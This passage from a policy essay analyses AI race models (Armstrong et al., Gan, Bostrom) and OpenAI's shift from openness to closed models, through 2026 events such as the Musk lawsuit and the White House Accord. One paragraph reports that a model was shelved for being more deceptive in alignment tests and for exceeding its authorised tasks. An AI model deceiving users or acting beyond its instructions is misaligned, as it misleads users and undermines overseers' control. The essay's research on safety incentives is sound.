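### Smaller leads and weaker enmity

Bostrom fears that openness will make the race closer and hopes that it will build goodwill. These effects correspond to a smaller lead Δ and lower enmity *e* in Δ/*e*, the 2013 formula that Armstrong and colleagues give for the leader's safety when capabilities are public. The following example uses invented numbers and appears in neither paper. If Δ is 0.2 and enmity is 0.8, safety is 0.25 and the chance of disaster is 75 per cent. If openness halves the lead to 0.1, safety falls to 0.125 and the chance of disaster rises to 87.5 per cent. If openness also cuts enmity to 0.1, safety rises to 1 and the chance of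 disaster falls to zero.

Openness makes this leader more careful only if it reduces enmity by a larger proportion than it reduces the lead. If it halves the lead, enmity has to fall below 0.4 before the leader takes more care. The lead is also likely to shrink before enmity falls, because rivals can use published code straight away, while trust takes time to build and depends on their believing that the sharing will continue.

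### If every laboratory publishes everything

Gan reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about sharing research. His model covers the period between an AI that can automate machine learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three laboratories compete for a commercial prize, and arriving a year before a rival multiplies a laboratory's odds of winning against that rival by about 2.5. A catastrophe caused by any laboratory ruins all three.

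Going more slowly gives safety research time to catch up. Gan measures the benefit as a reduction in total hazard, which is the monthly danger added up over the whole period. (A total of 1.39 means a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe.) Laboratories acting as one would accept another month's delay if it cut total hazard by at least 0.0025, which is the cost of waiting a month for their profits. A racing laboratory requires a cut of about 0.083. Its threshold is 0.005 higher because it counts only a third of the hazard that its own speed adds, and another 0.075 higher because it fears losing the prize.

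If every laboratory publishes all its capability findings immediately, they all advance together, so none can improve its odds by hurrying, and the 0.075 disappears. The 0.005 disappears too, because when one laboratory does more research, it brings forward everyone's arrival, including its own, by only a fraction of what it would have gained alone, and adds to the shared danger in the same proportion. Each laboratory therefore weighs time against danger as the whole industry would, and slows to the pace that a common rule would set.

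In Gan's main scenario, racing laboratories get through the period in 18 months with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. A shared rule lengthens the period to 69 months and lowers the chance to 6 per cent, but it nearly halts capability research, cutting its share of computing power from 50 per cent to 0.06 per cent. None of these times or probabilities is a forecast. The 18 months and 75 per cent are assumptions from a worked example that the AI Futures Project offered only as an illustration, and the 69 months and 6 per cent are outputs of the model.

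Gan gives three reasons why real openness would fall short of this ideal:

- **Delayed release.** A laboratory that publishes late has a head start until it does. With his numbers, six months' head start multiplies its odds against a rival by about 1.6.
- **Private research.** Work that a laboratory keeps to itself gives it a reason to speed up again.
- **Foreign rivals.** Published findings also reach laboratories abroad, which the model leaves out.

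Gan and Bostrom differ on whether a developer can still gain an advantage by hurrying when everyone shares their research. Bostrom assumes it can. In his example, a team that skips six months of control work finishes first and keeps the advantage, however much code it has in common with the others. Gan's laboratories all finish at the same time, so none can gain an advantage. The 2013 formula supports Bostrom's assumption. Safety is zero when no team has a lead and there is any enmity between them, because equally capable teams can still overtake each other by being less careful. Gan's laboratories can't do this because he fixes safety research at 5 per cent of computing power for each of them.

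Bostrom's premise seems closer to how developers would behave. Even if they all published every finding, a developer with more chips or fewer scruples could be the first to build and run a dangerous system. Gan's result does show that a close race is not dangerous in itself if nobody can profit from getting ahead. Partial openness could then be worse than secrecy or complete publication, because it would make the race closer while leaving rivals something to gain by winning.

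## OpenAI and other developers since 2016

AI development is now partly open. The leading American companies keep their best models closed, while Chinese companies give away the weights of very capable ones. OpenAI has changed the most, from a laboratory that promised openness to one that sells access to closed models, and some of its stated reasons closely resemble Bostrom's. The surviving documents show the same arguments circulating among a fairly small group of people, but they don't support the conclusion that Bostrom persuaded OpenAI.

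### Citations and shared acquaintances

The 2013 race model influenced later theory. Emery-Xu and colleagues adopted its rules and added an element of luck, and Roussel and colleagues tried to correct how it treats disasters. Gan cites it for showing that the value of arriving first can weaken the incentive to be safe, and Fudenberg and Koh cite it as an example of a game in which developers decide only once. But Gan, Fudenberg and Koh also draw on models of patent races from around 1980 onward, so they could probably have written similar papers without the 2013 model.

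The institute's work can be traced into AI companies mainly through people. According to the *FHI Annual Review 2016*, the institute hired Miles Brundage that year to work on AI policy. By 2019 he was at OpenAI, where he and two colleagues wrote *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019). They argued that competition could lead AI companies to invest too little in safety, even if most of them would prefer to be careful.

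That is close to the race model's argument, but Askell and colleagues make it more cautiously. They point out that latecomers can learn from the leader's research, so being first may be worth little. AI companies may also be racing to stay ahead, with no finishing line. Customers, liability law and regulation give companies some reason to be safe, though probably less than in other industries, partly because buyers can't easily judge how risky an AI system is.

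Allan Dafoe, who studies the politics of AI, appears even more often. Bostrom thanks him for comments on the openness paper, OpenAI thanked him in 2019 for feedback on its announcement of the language model GPT-2, and Fudenberg and Koh thank him for conversations about their 2026 paper. People like Brundage and Dafoe could easily have passed ideas on, but an acknowledgement doesn't show that those ideas changed anyone's decisions.

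### The emails of 2 January 2016

OpenAI announced its founding in December 2015. On 17 December the blog Slate Star Codex published "Should AI Be Open?", an essay criticizing the new laboratory's plan to share its work. Demis Hassabis of DeepMind emailed the essay to Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, on 2 January 2016. Hassabis wrote that open-sourcing AI was no "panacea" for safety and that there were good arguments that OpenAI's approach was "actually very dangerous", and he asked for Musk's counter-arguments. Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026) reproduces the exchange from court records.

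Ilya Sutskever, another founder, gave Musk his reading of the essay instead. He took the essay to be about a "hard takeoff", in which an AI's abilities grow extremely fast. If that happened and a safe AI was harder to build than an unsafe one, publishing everything would make it easy for an unscrupulous person with enough hardware to build the unsafe kind. Sutskever accepted that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. The "Open" in its name, he wrote, meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and it was "totally OK to not share the science". Until then, sharing everything was the right strategy because it helped with recruitment. Musk replied "Yup" about an hour after Hassabis wrote to him.

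This is very close to the policy of starting open and closing later that Bostrom considers in his paper. However, according to the institute's annual review, he finished the paper in April 2016, about three months after the emails. O'Reilly's *Four short links* (2016) had linked to it by 4 May. Someone might have seen a draft before the emails were sent, but they mention only the essay.

Sutskever's reasoning also differs a little from Bostrom's. Sutskever worries about a reckless outsider with a lot of computing power, while Bostrom worries mainly that a careful leader would have no time left for precautions, which could happen even if no rival was especially unscrupulous.

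Bostrom thanked Hassabis and two of his DeepMind colleagues for their comments. But Hassabis held his view before the paper came out, so he may have influenced Bostrom as much as Bostrom influenced him. Bostrom's earlier book *Superintelligence* could have shaped what all of them thought, but that would not be an effect of the paper.

OpenAI's founders were considering limits on release before the essay appeared. OpenAI (2024) published an email of 20 November 2015 in which Sam Altman, now its chief executive, proposed a bylaw requiring the board's consent to release any technology that might compromise the safety of humanity.

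### From the Charter to closed models

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI said that it was publishing most of its AI research but expected to publish less in future because of safety and security concerns. It also expected these concerns to make sharing research on safety, policy and standards more important. Bostrom had made much the same distinction between safety methods and other research.

The Charter also warns that late-stage development could become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". OpenAI therefore promised to stop competing with and start helping any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building artificial general intelligence before it did. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the other project succeeding within two years. In the terms of the 2013 game, this is a promise to have almost no enmity towards certain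 rivals and to merge with them at the end. However, OpenAI would decide for itself which rivals qualified, and the Charter also says OpenAI must stay at the cutting edge of AI capabilities.

These passages are the most likely examples of Bostrom influencing a company's policy, because they make the same points as his paper and were published about two years after it. But the Charter cites nobody, and Sutskever had already reached the same conclusion about publishing.

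Less than a year later, OpenAI applied the policy on publishing. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. OpenAI withheld the full model, its data and its training code, and released a much smaller version. It quoted the Charter, but its concern was that people might misuse the model to produce misleading news, impersonate others or automate spam. It released larger versions in stages and published the full model's weights that November.

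GPT-2 is therefore weak evidence that Bostrom's argument about races guided OpenAI. Nobody feared that a rival would use GPT-2 to win the race. OpenAI did recognise that other laboratories could reproduce the model, and hoped that withholding it would initially limit how many did so and give people time to discuss the consequences. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) calls the worry about GPT-2 "misplaced", but says it led to the company's strategy of releasing successive systems so that society can adapt to each one.

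OpenAI's need for money may also explain its move towards secrecy. By 2017 its founders had concluded that they would need billions of dollars for computing power. In an email that July, published by OpenAI, Sutskever wrote that the organisation should have the best AI results every year and "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage". A company that has to raise that much has a reason to keep valuable work to itself, whatever its views on safety.

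The same collection hints at the psychology that the race model assumes. In February 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind's chance of creating a "deep mind" was rising every year, that it was better to overestimate competitors than to underestimate them, and that OpenAI needed "a high sense of urgency". But he wanted that urgency to go into hiring, and did not mention taking fewer precautions.

OpenAI kept later flagship models such as GPT-4 closed. In August 2025 it released two models with open weights, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open models since GPT-2 (Jackson, 2025, *OpenAI Launches GPT-OSS, Its First 'Open' AI Models Since 2019*). The larger one performed about as well as o4-mini, one of OpenAI's closed models. According to heise online's *OpenAI publishes new open models*, OpenAI had postponed the release in July over security concerns and apparently wanted to compete with Chinese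 developers. Bostrom was mainly concerned with how openness affects competition, but in this case competition may have led OpenAI to be more open.

OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* repeated the Charter's promise to help a rival, but Altman's 2026 principles leave it out. He expects only that there will be "periods" when OpenAI has to work with governments and other developers to solve serious safety problems before going further. He also wants to put general AI "in the hands of as many people as possible", which sounds like the hope Musk expressed in 2015. But a company can give everyone access to a product without publishing anything about how it works, so this isn't openness in Bostrom's sense.

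### Musk v. Altman

Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018. In 2024 he sued, accusing Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, of abandoning its charitable mission and profiting from it. His lawyer told the jury that OpenAI had given up its commitments to safety and to open-sourcing its technology.

Long before the trial, OpenAI (2024) had answered the point about openness in a March post, which quoted the exchange between Sutskever and Musk as proof that Musk knew the mission did not require open-sourcing artificial general intelligence. The quotation stops just before Sutskever's remark that sharing everything was right for the time being. At the trial, according to KTVU's *Live updates*, OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy asked why Musk had launched his own AI company as a for-profit business if he really believed that such work belonged in an open-source non-profit.

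The court dismissed Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI without ruling on whether the company had ever owed anyone openness. Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that the nine jurors took less than two hours to agree that Musk had sued too late, and that the judge accepted their finding. The limit was three years, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). Musk's lawyer said that he would appeal.

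### Open weights in 2026

The strongest open-weight models are now Chinese and some months behind the best closed ones. American companies use them widely because they are cheap, easy to customise and good enough for many purposes. A November 2026 report by the Republican chairmen of two House committees gave Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor as examples. According to The Record, the chairmen called the trend a security risk and wanted to bar the models from federal contract work and build up American alternatives.

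Bostrom predicted, in part, that openness would let more people use AI close to the state of the art, and it has. But most of the companies that download these models have no plans to build a superintelligence. Weights let a company run and adapt a model, but they don't include instructions for training a better one, which also takes computing power that few companies have.

The effect on the race is harder to judge. Bostrom imagined openness among the leading developers, which would help followers catch the leader. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which make the strongest models, keep the weights of their best ones private, so released weights can't be the reason those three are so close to one another. Most released weights come from developers behind them and mainly help others who are further back.

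A larger group of followers would change nothing in the 2013 game with public capabilities, because the leader's safety depends only on its lead over the runner-up. It would matter in Bostrom's argument, because a larger group is more likely to include a developer that goes ahead without safeguards.

A lead of some months may or may not be long enough for the six-month pause in Bostrom's example. Nobody knows how far behind the Chinese developers would be if American laboratories had published less, or how the followers would have done without one another's model weights. The present gap is consistent with his prediction, but also with openness having had little effect.

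### Safeguards that depend on rivals

Some developers have said in advance that they might relax their safeguards in response to a rival's behaviour. OpenAI added such a clause in April 2025 to its Preparedness Framework, which describes its safeguards against severe harm. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements after confirming that the risks have changed and announcing the decision. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 had a similar clause, on the grounds that the company would add little to the danger if a rival was already causing it.

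Armstrong and colleagues built the same idea into their game, in which a careful team that loses the race protects nobody. But their teams cut safety without seeing what others have done, whereas these clauses apply only after a rival has acted or is about to. The clauses are closer to Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which firms stay careful as long as they see others doing so. They show that the companies take this pressure seriously, but not that either has given in to it.

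OpenAI's treatment of GPT-6.1 Astra is evidence on the other side. Reuters reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved the model, which it had planned to release in October 2026. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a system behaves as its developer intends. According to The Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do.

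A company that thought any delay would lose it the race would probably not have done this. But the episode doesn't refute the 2013 model, which predicts full precautions when a leader is far enough ahead or when skimping on safety gains it little. An AI model that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is also a worse product, so safety and commercial interest may have favored the same decision in this case, a possibility that the game excludes. The delay was also short, as OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, and a company can continue its research after shelving a release.

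### Pacing and the White House Accord

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for "pacing the frontier", or slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions can catch up. Fudenberg and Koh report that Altman, Hassabis and Musk soon voiced support, and more than 1,300 computer scientists signed a letter urging the American government to back an international effort to develop the necessary tools. Critics warned that government intervention could mostly protect the profits of companies already in the lead.

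Public support for slowing down does not amount to an agreement to do it. Askell and colleagues had listed conditions that make cooperation between AI companies more likely. It helps if companies trust each other, gain from cooperating, and lose if they all fail to cooperate. It also helps if a company risks little by cooperating when others don't, and gains little by not cooperating when others do. Statements of support may improve trust, but they don't change the last two conditions, so a company that slowed down alone could still lose its position.

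Gan reaches a similar conclusion with his model. If one laboratory adopts the speed that would be best for the industry, its rivals slow down only part of the way, and the risk falls much less than it would if every laboratory had to adopt that speed.

Competition law is a further obstacle. On 18 September 2026 a group of chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company. According to the Associated Press, they claimed that the company leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow exemption from antitrust law so that companies could talk about safety, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. In the 2013 paper, Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams merge or reach agreements with one another, but this would be awkward for real companies because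 competition authorities exist partly to prevent both.

On 29 September the same four companies joined Meta and Nvidia in signing the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They promised controls and audits at four levels, but as Gan points out, the Accord has no penalties and does not limit how fast they develop AI. Reuters reported in December that they had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month.

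The auditors somewhat resemble the neutral third party that Bostrom proposed, but he also wanted that party to monitor the developers' progress and help settle disputes. Fudenberg and Koh's results suggest that monitoring progress matters because companies can keep each other to a slower pace only if they find out quickly when one of them speeds up. An auditor who checks a company's safety controls may learn nothing about its pace, or may not be free to tell the company's rivals.

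Gan expects the Accord to have no effect on speed, because each company still gains just as much by arriving early. Audits could make companies put more effort into safety, but in his model the benefit is limited. If every laboratory had to spend a quarter of its computing power on safety, the chance of catastrophe in his main scenario would fall from the assumed 75 per cent to about 54, compared with about 4 per cent if they also coordinated their speed. The Accord also binds only American companies, so even a version with a speed limit would not cover the Chinese developers whose models much of American industry already uses.
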